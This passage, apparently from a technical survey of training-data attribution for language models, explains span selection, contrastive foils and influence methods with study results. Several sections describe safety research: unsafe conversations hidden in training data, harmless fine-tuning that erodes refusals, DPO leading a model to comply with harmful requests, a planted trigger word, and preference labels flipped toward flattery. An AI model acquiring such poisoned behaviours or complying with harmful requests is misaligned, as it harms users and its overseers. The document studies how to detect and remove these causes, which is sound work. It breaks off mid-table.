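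A check that takes less compute is to edit the premise to "Canberra" and see whether the model still answers "Sydney". If it does, the written premise didn't determine the answer, and explaining only the answer loses little. The benchmark from Yu and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because its answers are one token long.

### Scoring every token of the response

An engineer who doesn't know which span to choose could score each token separately. With EK-FAC, each token needs its own pass through the training data, or enough memory to keep all the gradients apart. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by replacing the Hessian with random sampling.

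They start from the finished model and take many small, noisy training steps, with a pull that keeps the parameters near their starting point. Along the way they record the loss on every token of the training texts and of the response. The score is the covariance of two of these losses across the sampled parameters w:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_s,y_t)=\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\ell_{z_s}(w),\,\ell_{y_t}(w)\big)$$

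When the target is a log-probability, a training token has a positive score if it and the response token tend to become easier or harder to predict together. The sign flips when the target is a loss. In a simple model with a single best set of parameters, the leading term of this covariance is the ordinary influence score. One set of samples is enough to compute the scores for every pair of training and response tokens.

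The EK-FAC version of "per-token influence" measures each training token's effect on the entire response, rather than on each response token separately. Summing the Bayesian scores over the response tokens gives the same kind of quantity. The difference hardly matters for a single span chosen in advance, because EK-FAC needs only one masked gradient, but it does matter for comparing many spans.

In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian scores linked words to their translations ("She" and "elle"), numerals to number words ("3" and "three"), and "objectives" to "goals". Kreer and colleagues also scored a whole response, a chatbot's description of its objective function, against 400 training texts. Neither method's top-scoring texts made immediate sense. The Bayesian method gave high scores to texts that shared common tokens with the response, including periods. Kreer and colleagues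 found the token-by-token scores consistently easier to interpret.

Being easy to interpret is weak evidence that scores are accurate, though. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter model on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts and compared the scores with the actual changes in loss. Even with the best settings from a wide search, the Bayesian scores had a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain gradient products. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models. On image classifiers, their method matched EK-FAC. For language models, then, the token-by-token table is a good way to look for candidate spans, which a more accurate method can score.

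### Attributing a statement of confidence

The span can be something other than a fact, such as a chatbot's statement of how sure it is. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked where such statements come from. A model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was correct. For each case, they used BM25 to find ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the number given. They compared the two groups by the cosine between each text's gradient and the gradient for the test case.

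Xia and colleagues divide the number of pairs in which the text about the subject scored higher by the number in which the text about confidence scored higher. Across five sets of questions, this ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, 1.16 for OLMo-7B and 0.78 for OLMo2-13B. They suggest that OLMo2-13B, the larger model, may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

However, the calculation doesn't isolate the statement of confidence. Xia and colleagues' formula takes the loss on the question, the answer, the request and the stated probability together. When they repeated the analysis without the stated probability, the three figures were 1.41, 1.17 and 0.75. This is better read as a sign that the stated probability had almost no effect on the result, though they take it as a sign that the method is robust. The scores may mostly reflect the other text, including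 the researchers' request for a "probability", which would match training texts about probabilities.

A mask would fix this by making the target the log-probability of the stated number alone, with the question, answer and request as context. Holding the answer fixed is right in this case because we want to explain why the model was so sure of the answer it gave. Some of the credit would still go to texts that taught the model to reply with a decimal between 0 and 1.

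### Unsafe words in a long reply

Spans matter in practice to safety researchers because a harmful response can consist mostly of harmless words. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution could find unsafe conversations hidden in a training set.

In the first test, Pan and colleagues mixed 97 unsafe conversations from one dataset into about 42,000 harmless ones. In the second, they mixed in 65 from another dataset. They trained models on each mixture and tried to trace the models' behavior back to the unsafe conversations. This worked poorly when the behavior they tried to explain was the models' own unsafe responses. They report that the unsafe tokens have unusually strong gradients, but that the many neutral tokens outweigh them in the sum.

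Their remedy is to use a different target instead of a mask. A safety classifier flags a small number of suspicious training conversations, people check them, and the confirmed ones become the target. On the first dataset, this method found the hidden conversations better than the best safety classifier, scoring 52% against 44.5% on a measure where 100% is perfect. On the second, it did worse, scoring 74.1% against 85.9%. After they removed the 100 top-ranked conversations from the second dataset and retrained Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response fell from 50% to 5%, though the test had only 20 prompts.

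*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports a similar comparison on a model with 1 billion parameters. Replacing reference examples with the model's own unsafe responses lowered the score of plain gradient products from 0.483 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 0.999 to 0.004 on another. On a third dataset, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.210.

These results show that the choice of target matters a great deal, but they don't show that neutral words are the cause. The confirmed conversations are also whole texts that contain neutral words. They come from the same datasets as the conversations still hidden, so the two groups may share a format. Kim and colleagues found that gradients respond strongly to answer format. Masking the neutral tokens in the model's own responses would test the neutral-word explanation directly.

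### Spans chosen by matching

A program can also choose the spans. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that highlights parts of a chatbot's response that appear word for word in its training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds, in these steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
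2. Multiply together how common each token in a stretch is, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. This favors long stretches with rare words. A response of 458 tokens, the average in their test, keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and rank the documents by their BM25 score against the whole prompt and response.

The tool doesn't use gradients or a target. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents it finds as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it. For example, a web page that says "Many people think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but they are wrong" would match the chatbot's claim exactly. The tool is still useful for checking where a phrase has appeared before, and a reader who opens that page will learn that the claim is false.

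Matching also misses whatever the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a match, so longer snippets were split into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that matches also can't show how a model combined several sources in a translation, a poem or a chain of reasoning.

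The matching spans may also lie outside the part of the response that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision takes only a few words, so it could never contain a large share of the copied tokens, but someone who relied on the highlights would still spend nearly all their time on other text.

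### Choosing the span

In the fact-tracing tests, the prompt template determines which tokens to explain. For an ordinary response, someone has to choose them, and they can't tell from the scores whether they chose poorly, because any span produces a ranking of training examples.

A span can start too late, as when the engineer marks the conclusion but the error is in the premise. It can also be too short. If the span is only "Sydney", the words "The capital of Australia is" are treated as fixed context, so attribution will miss the texts that taught the chatbot to answer flatly instead of expressing doubt. The engineer may want to find those texts, since the same wrong answer would have done less harm if it had begun with "I'm not sure, but I think".

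One way to find where a response went wrong is to cut it off at different points and let the model finish it many times from each point. In the parliament example, the model gives the wrong answer 58% of the time from the start, and 90% of the time once it has written that the capital is Sydney. That jump suggests the response went wrong at the premise that Sydney is the capital. An error that builds up gradually, such as a reply that becomes more flattering with each sentence, may show no jump, and then no short span will capture it.

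The engineer can also score several spans and compare the rankings, which takes little extra computation because a span's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. But someone who tries many spans and reports the one with the most convincing training texts has let the results determine which behavior to explain. It is safer to choose the span before looking at any training texts.

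## Comparing an error with its corrected version

When "Sydney" is the marked span, texts that make every Australian city more likely still get credit, and deleting one of them may lower the probability of "Canberra" more than that of "Sydney". Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) argue in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* that this matters to anyone who traces errors to fix them, because they want the right answer to become more probable than the wrong one, and making the wrong one less probable doesn't ensure that. They instead trace the log-probability of the error minus that of a corrected version.

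In a classifier with two labels, the subtraction doesn't change how training examples rank. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the difference between their logarithms is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which gives the same ranking as log p. In open-ended text, however, probability taken from an error can go to many other sentences, most of which aren't the right answer.

The contrast can matter even with ten labels, so Ladhak and colleagues may go too far in saying that it is also unnecessary with a few labels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a simple classifier on pictures of ten kinds of clothing and computed exactly how one training step on each example changed several targets. The examples ranked very differently by their effect on the hard margin, which compares a label with its strongest competitor, than by their effect on the loss.

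The difference between two log-probabilities can improve while the right answer becomes less likely. Suppose the chatbot says "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 30%, and after some data cleaning it says them 10% and 20% of the time. "Canberra" is now twice as likely as "Sydney", but the chatbot is right less often than before. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes this problem in preference training, where a method can widen the gap between good and bad responses mainly by making many responses less probable. An engineer can check for it by looking at the two scores separately before subtracting them. A text that makes "Sydney" more likely and "Canberra" less likely is safer to delete than one that makes both more likely.

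### How the method works

The full method has four steps:

1. Collect a few outputs that contain the same kind of error, and edit each one as little as possible to correct it. A summary can be right in many ways, so Ladhak and colleagues use the correct version closest to the error.
2. For each training example, subtract its influence on the corrected outputs from its influence on the errors.
3. Estimate this difference with a few steps of training instead of products of gradients.
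4. Train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, and use it to rank the whole training set.

For the third step, start from a saved copy of the model. A few gradient steps toward the errors ŷ give the parameters θ^ŷ, and the same number of steps from the same starting point toward the corrections y give θ^y. The score of a training example z is

$$S(z)=L(z,\theta^{y})-L(z,\theta^{\hat y})$$

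An example scores high if the model finds it harder to predict after learning the corrections than after learning the errors. With a single small step of size η, this is approximately

$$S(z)\approx\eta\,\big[\nabla L(\hat y)-\nabla L(y)\big]^{\top}\nabla L(z)$$

which is η times the contrastive score with nothing in place of the Hessian. The procedure is faster than computing gradient products because it never needs the gradient of a training example. It only has to run each example through the two updated models.

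Ladhak and colleagues added the classifier because their scores were very accurate at the top of the ranking but less reliable when they tried to find more than half of the errors. The classifier learns what the top examples have in common and can recognize others like them. Its output isn't an influence score, so it can flag an example that looks like a data error but had no effect on the model.

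### Finding planted errors

To test the method, Ladhak and colleagues planted false statements in XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries. Where an article and its summary both mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary half the time. This produced 2,383 false summaries, about 1.2% of the data. They made three similar swaps, then trained BART-base, a small language model, on the altered data. For each swap, they made foils by restoring the original name in five model-generated summaries that repeated the error.

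The table gives average precision, which is 100 if all the planted errors rank above everything else. A random ranking scores about 0.8.

| Method | England to China | Wales to Scotland | Australia to France | London to Belfast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.7 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| BARTScore (compares internal representations) | 9.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| TracIn | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
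| Ladhak and colleagues | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 93.2 |

The gap is large, but the baselines received only the errors, while the contrastive method also received the corrections. The corrections show which word is wrong and reverse the substitution that created the false summaries. Someone with the same information could probably do well by searching for summaries that mention Belfast when the article mentions only London.

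Ladhak and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered, using only the swap from London to Belfast:

| Influence estimate | Contrast | Classifier | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Yes | Yes | 96.4 |
| Gradient steps | Yes | No | 86.5 |
| Gradient steps | No | No | 17.7 |
| TracIn | No | No | 2.1 |
| TracIn | Yes | Yes | 86.8 |

The removals are cumulative, so the version without the contrast also lacks the classifier. Removing the contrast after the classifier lowered the score by about 69 points, from 86.5 to 17.7. (Ladhak and colleagues describe the drop as almost 80 points, which is the difference from the full method.) With both additions in place, using gradient steps instead of TracIn raised the score by about 10 points. They didn't test TracIn with the contrast alone, so it isn't clear how much of TracIn's 85-point gain came from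 each addition. The classifier may matter more for other swaps. For Wales and Scotland, precision without it seems to have been about 68.

Even without the contrast, the gradient steps ranked a randomly chosen planted error above a randomly chosen other example about 93% of the time. But only 0.6% of the summaries contained this error, so the 7% of other examples that ranked higher outnumbered the planted errors by more than ten to one. Adding the contrast moved those other examples down the list.

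### Retraining without the errors

Planted errors are unusually uniform, so Ladhak and colleagues also tried real ones. BART-large, trained to summarize *New York Times* articles, named a person who wasn't in the article in 18.05% of its summaries. They corrected 20 of these summaries by hand, ranked the training data, removed the top examples and retrained:

| Method | Error rate after removing 20,000 examples | After removing 50,000 |
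|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 16.04% | 14.81% |
| BARTScore | 15.00% | 14.27% |
| TracIn | 17.16% | 17.86% |
| Ladhak and colleagues | 11.90% | 5.24% |

A simple rule also did well. Removing the 23,000 training examples whose summaries named someone absent from the article lowered the error rate to 7.14%. It also slightly raised the overlap between the model's summaries and human-written ones, from 44.5 to 44.9, while removing 50,000 examples with the contrastive method lowered it to 42.5. A rule seems the better choice when someone can write one for the error, and the contrastive method is for errors that are easier to correct than to define.

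The second real test used E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions written from structured data. Five corrected descriptions were enough to reduce the rate of factual errors and omissions from 6.08 to 2.76. Removing the same number of examples with TracIn reduced it to 5.08. A set of handwritten rules reduced it to 1.43 but took far more work.

These experiments are a few years old, and both versions of BART have under half a billion parameters. The training data for each task also contained many examples of the mistake. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help if a model makes an error by overgeneralizing from accurate data. In that case, the training data may contain no false post about Sydney to delete.

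### Safe answers and preference pairs

Later researchers have used the same subtraction on larger models, often with a safe answer as the foil. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) studied why further training on harmless examples can make a chatbot more willing to help with harmful requests. They paired each of ten harmful requests with a harmful answer and a safe one. They then scored each harmless training example by taking its gradient's similarity to the average gradient of the harmful answers and subtracting its similarity to the average gradient of the safe ones.

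To check the ranking, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring or the 100 lowest-scoring examples and measured how often it gave harmful answers to 520 test requests:

| Dataset | Target | Highest-scoring 100 | Lowest-scoring 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful minus safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
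| Dolly | Harmful minus safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

Without the safe answers, the ranking was useless on Alpaca and backward on Dolly. With them, it put the more damaging examples at the top in both datasets. The Dolly result is less clear because 100 random examples gave only 8.2%, which suggests that even the lowest-scoring examples did some damage.

The foil can also come from a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses and then guides a chatbot's training. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for bad labels in the training data of a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. If r is the reward, the loss on a pair is

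$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{better})-r(\text{worse})\big)$$

This is the logistic margin loss with rewards in place of log-probabilities. Their target was this loss on a separate set of trusted pairs.

The choice of trusted pairs determined which kind of bad label the influence scores identified. Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of the training labels to favor longer responses, and found them using 2,629 trusted pairs in which the better response was short and helpful. In another training set, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor flattery, and found them using only 171 trusted pairs in which the better response was objective. In both cases, influence scores were better at finding the flipped labels than GPT-4o and several methods that look for outliers. They also applied the method to the original labels, and human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabeled.

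### Choosing a foil

The foil should differ from the actual output in the property under investigation and, ideally, in nothing else. A minimal edit comes closest to this, and Sindlinger and colleagues use the same subtraction to test attribution methods on minimal pairs. For text that a model writes from left to right, some of the cancellation is exact. Suppose an error ŷ and its correction y differ only at token k, and let c be the prompt plus everything before that token. Then

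$$\log p(\hat y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x)=\log\frac{p(\hat y_k\mid c)}{p(y_k\mid c)}+\sum_{t>k}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid c,\hat y_k,\dots)}{p(y_t\mid c,y_k,\dots)}$$

No word before the edit is a target on the right, so "Great question!" drops out. The words after the edit don't cancel, because they follow different words in the two versions. If the chatbot wrote "Sydney, home of the Opera House", replacing only the city gives "Canberra, home of the Opera House", and texts about the Opera House will get credit for favoring "Sydney". The engineer can avoid this by ending both versions at the city's name.

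The engineer could instead use the model's second choice, which is sure to be plausible and needs no editing. This works well for a short answer if the second choice is the answer the engineer cares about, but it may be another error, such as "Melbourne". For a whole response, the second choice is often a paraphrase of the first. Comparing "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with "Australia's capital is Sydney" would explain the word order rather than the error. Pooling every other token into one foil doesn't help, since it gives the same ranking as using no foil.

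A refusal is the right foil for asking why the model answered at all. With "I don't know" as the foil, the engineer would find texts that taught the chatbot to answer confidently, including texts that correctly name Canberra. But the results would also depend on how the refusal is worded, so it makes sense to use several phrasings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced training responses with statements saying the model can't answer, and used many phrasings so that the results wouldn't depend on one.

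A natural way to study what a stage of training changed is to compare the model's answer with one from before that stage. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire's researchers subtracted the earlier model's activations for its refusal from the later model's activations for its answer. They then looked for training pairs in which the activations for the preferred response differed from those for the rejected one in the same direction.

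Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, and swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. A gradient method that targeted 150 pairs of harmful and harmless answers reduced the behavior more than this ranking did when only a few pairs were removed, but less when 30,000 were. Comparing against the earlier model's answer doesn't isolate one behavior, because DPO also changed the model's formatting and made some responses longer. The researchers therefore chose 150 prompts for which only the later model complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present, then averaged the differences.

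Sometimes nobody can say what the right answer would have been, but a judge can compare several answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied a model that became harmful in general after training on bad advice about one subject. They generated ten answers to each test question and had another language model rate them. If rᵢ is the rating of answer yᵢ for harmfulness and r̄ is the average for that question, their target is, up to scale,

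$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\log p(y_i\mid x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)\big[\log p(y_i\mid x)-\log p(y_j\mid x)\big]$$

The left side gives a positive weight to answers that are more harmful than average and a negative weight to the others. The weights add up to zero, so anything all the answers share, such as being in English, cancels out. The right side is the same calculation written as a comparison of every pair of answers, with more weight on pairs whose ratings differ more. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides this calculation in an open-source library.

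Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 7B to check the scores. After training on bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest scores lowered this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing 20% at random made little difference. But averaging can't remove features that correlate with the ratings. If the harmful answers also tend to be short, the target will partly reflect their length.

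### Two faults in one response

One of the E2E descriptions used by Ladhak and colleagues has two faults. It places a coffee shop called Fitzbillies in the city centre when it should be in the riverside area, and it leaves out that the shop is English. Their corrected version fixes both faults at once. The invented scores below show what happens if we correct them separately:

| Training description | No foil | Foil corrects the location | Foil adds "English" | Foil does both |
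|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a riverside shop in the city centre | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leaves out a restaurant's type of food | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Is accurate, with the same sentence pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no foil, the accurate description ranks first because it resembles the response. A foil that corrects only the location identifies the description with the wrong location, and a foil that only adds "English" identifies the one with an omission. A foil that makes both corrections identifies both descriptions but doesn't show which caused which fault. That is fine for cleaning a dataset, but explaining one fault requires a foil that leaves the other uncorrected.

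Several foils may lead to the same explanation. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* tests 10,000 foils for common words in GPT-2 and groups those with similar explanations. These explanations identify words in the prompt rather than training texts, but an analyst could group foils by their training-data rankings in the same way and examine one from each group.

### Foils that mislead

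If the foil and the original response differ in length, part of their shared style remains in the target. Subtracting the gradient of a 20-token refusal from that of a 100-token answer leaves 80 copies of the component that the tokens' gradients share, so texts in that style rank high regardless of topic. Averaging over tokens before subtracting removes this component, but the target is then no longer the relative probability of the two responses. He et al. found that raw gradients favored short examples, so they normalized the gradients. They also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, which keeps long harmful answers from outweighing short refusals.

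Matching the lengths of the two answers doesn't help if their formats differ. The harmless examples that He and colleagues found to be most damaging were often lists or math problems. A helpful answer to a harmful request is often a list of steps, while a refusal usually isn't, so the contrast may have picked up format as well as willingness to comply. This is more plausible because Kim and colleagues found that answer format strongly affects gradient similarity. The retraining results show that the selected examples did damage the model's safety, but not whether the lists mattered because of their format or their content. A refusal written as a list would be a better comparison for separating the two.

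A foil that the model would almost never write causes a different problem. At the first token where the two versions differ, the probabilities of the two tokens don't matter much, because the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. This isn't true of later tokens, where improbable tokens get the most weight. If the foil contains many improbable words, they can dominate the subtraction, and the ranking will mostly show which texts make those words more or less likely.

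Text in an unnatural position can also mislead. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tested two targets. One used "QZXBT" where it occurred in the model's real responses, and the other placed it at the start of a reply. Over three training runs, the cosine similarities between each target's gradient and the gradient of "QZXBT" in real responses were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 for the natural position, and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 for the artificial one. The comparison gives the natural position some built-in advantage, and neither target had a foil, but a handwritten foil can also mislead by placing text in an unnatural position.

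Nautiyal also tried a well-matched contrast, taking the gradient of a sentence containing "QZXBT" and subtracting the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word instead. After adjusting for how fluent each response was, this target ranked responses containing "QZXBT" above the others 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where chance is 50%. The second model's figure fell from 62% to 53% when Nautiyal generated new responses from that model. A well-matched foil removes some irrelevant differences from the target, but the remaining signal can still be too weak to find in the gradient of a whole response.

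## Tests with minimal pairs from grammar and factual knowledge

Nobody knows which training texts were responsible for an ordinary chatbot reply, so when two targets lead to different texts, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Minimal pairs from grammar come close to providing one. The sentences "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" are a minimal pair that differs in one word, and only "himself" obeys the rule that a reflexive pronoun matches the noun it refers to. A researcher can remove every training sentence that contains a reflexive pronoun and train a second model on the rest. If the second model no longer prefers the correct sentence, the removed sentences must have contributed to that preference, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top. The researcher can then compare targets by keeping the model, corpus and method fixed and counting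 how many of the removed sentences the method finds with each target.

With planted errors, such as the altered news summaries, researchers also know which training examples a tracing method should find, but only for mistakes they wrote themselves. Minimal pairs extend the test to things a model learns from ordinary text.

### The retraining test

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues ran this test on models with the GPT-2 design, which they trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The largest had 356 million parameters. They chose four grammatical phenomena. For each one they trained a second model from scratch on the same text minus the sentences that show the phenomenon. The table gives accuracy with 5.6 billion tokens, where guessing would score 50%:

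| Phenomenon | Correct | Incorrect | Full model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |

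Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question nearby. The wh-island pairs test whether the model keeps a question word next to its noun.

Removing the sentences with existential "there" made little difference. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some badly formatted sentences and that the construction is easy to learn. For the attribution test, they kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong: 69 for existential "there", 191 for wh-islands, 33 for polarity items and 354 for reflexives.

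To test factual knowledge, they used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. A model had to rank the right answer above about 30 others in three phrasings. They kept the facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 for the main corpus and 3,221 for another model trained on Wikipedia. They then removed every sentence that names both entities of a fact the full model had learned. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that name it without the other.

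Accuracy fell by less than four points on either corpus, leaving only 52 facts to trace in one and 261 in the other. With these sentences removed, the Wikipedia model also got 158 facts right that it had gotten wrong before. Sindlinger and colleagues think removing the sentences about one fact can help a model with another. For example, a model trained on no text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

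Filtering sometimes improved grammar too. With 68 million tokens, the model trained without reflexive sentences scored 3.6 points higher on reflexives than the model trained on the full data. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), which removed the sentences that directly show several other constructions, suggests that such sentences can be unusually complex, so the remaining text may be easier to learn from. The improvement could also be due to chance, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once.

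### What ranks in the top ten

They then ranked 5 million sampled sentences by contrastive score, subtracting each sentence's influence on the incorrect member of a pair from its influence on the correct one. They did this with three methods. GradSim compares plain gradients by their cosine. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the final correction to the estimated curvature. TrackStar, described earlier, uses a simpler curvature estimate. The table shows what percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences had the phenomenon:

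| Phenomenon | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

For facts, the best results were 35% on the main corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

These percentages are approximate. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences that the wh-island filter caught were real examples, and the filter missed 38% of the real ones. The polarity result is based on 33 pairs. The reflexive result depends on how the study identifies pairs the model has learned. Sindlinger and colleagues compare total log-probabilities, which tend to be higher for sentences with fewer tokens, and their tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives whole. When they divided the log-probabilities by length, 222 reflexive pairs counted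 as learned and K-FAC's precision rose to 46%, but the order of the three methods stayed the same.

BM25, the text-search baseline, found reflexives perfectly, but this result was almost guaranteed. The filter identifies reflexive sentences by looking for words such as "himself", and the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ in exactly that word. Subtracting their BM25 scores leaves a search for "himself", and the filter counts every sentence containing it as a success. BM25 also matched K-FAC on wh-islands, which is harder to explain because the two sentences in such a pair contain the same words. Elsewhere it did worse than the best influence method.

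On factual knowledge, BM25 worked much better when it ranked by the correct sentence alone than when it subtracted the score for the incorrect one. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" removes "Paris" from the search, so a sentence about French cheese scores as high as one about the French capital. A contrast can remove part of what the analyst is looking for if the method treats a sentence as a list of separate words.

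The influence methods also favored sentences that name only one of the two entities. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences named only one and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to normalization, because dividing by gradient length makes a single mention count for more in a very short text. Similarly, in the earlier fact-tracing results, TrackStar's top passages often didn't state the fact.

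Precision on facts is low partly because the definition of success is strict. A sentence counts only if it names both entities, but the filter also removed many sentences that name just one. If the top-ranked sentence names only a little-known author, it counts as a miss, even though it may be one of the sentences whose removal made the model forget the author's birthplace.

Retrieved sentences that lacked the grammatical phenomenon were often still related to it. For a reflexive pair, a typical example would be "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but connects a boy with a masculine pronoun. Such sentences made up more of the top ten for models trained on more text. The retrieved sentences that did contain the phenomenon usually shared a specific word with the query. Among the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, 96% contained the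 same pronoun as the query. For polarity items, 79% contained the same item.

### The correct sentence alone, or the contrast

Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. For existential "there", wh-islands and facts, this gave nearly the same precision as the contrast. For polarity items and reflexives, the contrast did much better. Ranking by influence against the incorrect sentence alone worked less well than using the correct one.

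They explain that the incorrect sentence contributes less because it is only one of many errors the model must avoid. "The boy hurt himself" has one right pronoun, but "herself", "themselves" and others would all be wrong. Similarly, a fact has one right answer, supported by training sentences, and many wrong ones. This explains why the two rankings agree on facts, but it doesn't explain the gap on reflexives, where the wrong form is also one of many.

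The gap probably depends on how much of the correct sentence the phenomenon takes up, though they don't test this. "There are few cars" is an existential sentence from its first word, so texts that resemble it in almost any way tend to be existential sentences too. "Which girls ran?" is a type of question that is rare in written text. But "The boy hurt" could begin many sentences, and texts about boys or injuries can outrank those with reflexives. The incorrect sentence also begins with "The boy hurt", so subtracting its score lowers many of these texts in the ranking. For "I'm not playing anymore", texts about playing cause the same problem.

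For facts, the words shared with the rest of the query probably help find the right sentences, because a sentence that mentions Paris is more likely than most to mention France.

If this explanation is right, putting the same constructions inside longer sentences should reduce precision for the correct sentence alone, even for existential "there", while precision for the contrast should fall less. This matters for anyone who wants to explain a chatbot reply without a foil, because most replies are much longer than these test sentences.

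Sindlinger and colleagues say the contrast is unavailable in realistic settings because it requires a minimal pair and knowing which member is correct. This is true when someone wants to find where a fluent paragraph came from, but someone tracing a known error usually has both, because they have the error and can write the correction.

### Subtracting normalized scores

Sindlinger and colleagues expect the contrast to isolate the phenomenon because the two sentences differ only in that respect. The scaling described in their appendix weakens this argument. Following Chang and colleagues, they scale the training and query gradients each to length one, so each score is a cosine and the contrast is the difference between two cosines.

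For a single query, as Barshan and colleagues point out, scaling the query gradient doesn't affect the ranking, but a contrast has two query gradients, which can differ in length. Let g be the gradient of a training text, scaled to length one, and let q₊ and q₋ be the gradients for the correct and incorrect sentences, after any curvature correction. Suppose both contain a shared part s, so that q₊ = s + u₊ and q₋ = s + u₋. Subtracting the gradients directly gives u₊ − u₋, and the shared part disappears. Subtracting the cosines gives

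$$\left(\frac{q_+}{\lVert q_+\rVert}-\frac{q_-}{\lVert q_-\rVert}\right)\cdot g=\left[\left(\frac{1}{\lVert q_+\rVert}-\frac{1}{\lVert q_-\rVert}\right)s+\frac{u_+}{\lVert q_+\rVert}-\frac{u_-}{\lVert q_-\rVert}\right]\cdot g$$

The shared part disappears only if the two gradients have the same length.

An invented example shows the effect. Let the shared part have length 8. The correct sentence adds 6 in the direction that favors it, for a total length of 10. The incorrect sentence adds 15 in the opposite direction, for a total length of 17. Three training texts then score as follows:

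| Training text | Shared part of g | Preference part of g | Subtract, then score | Normalize, then subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording, weakly favors the correct sentence | 0.96 | 0.28 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
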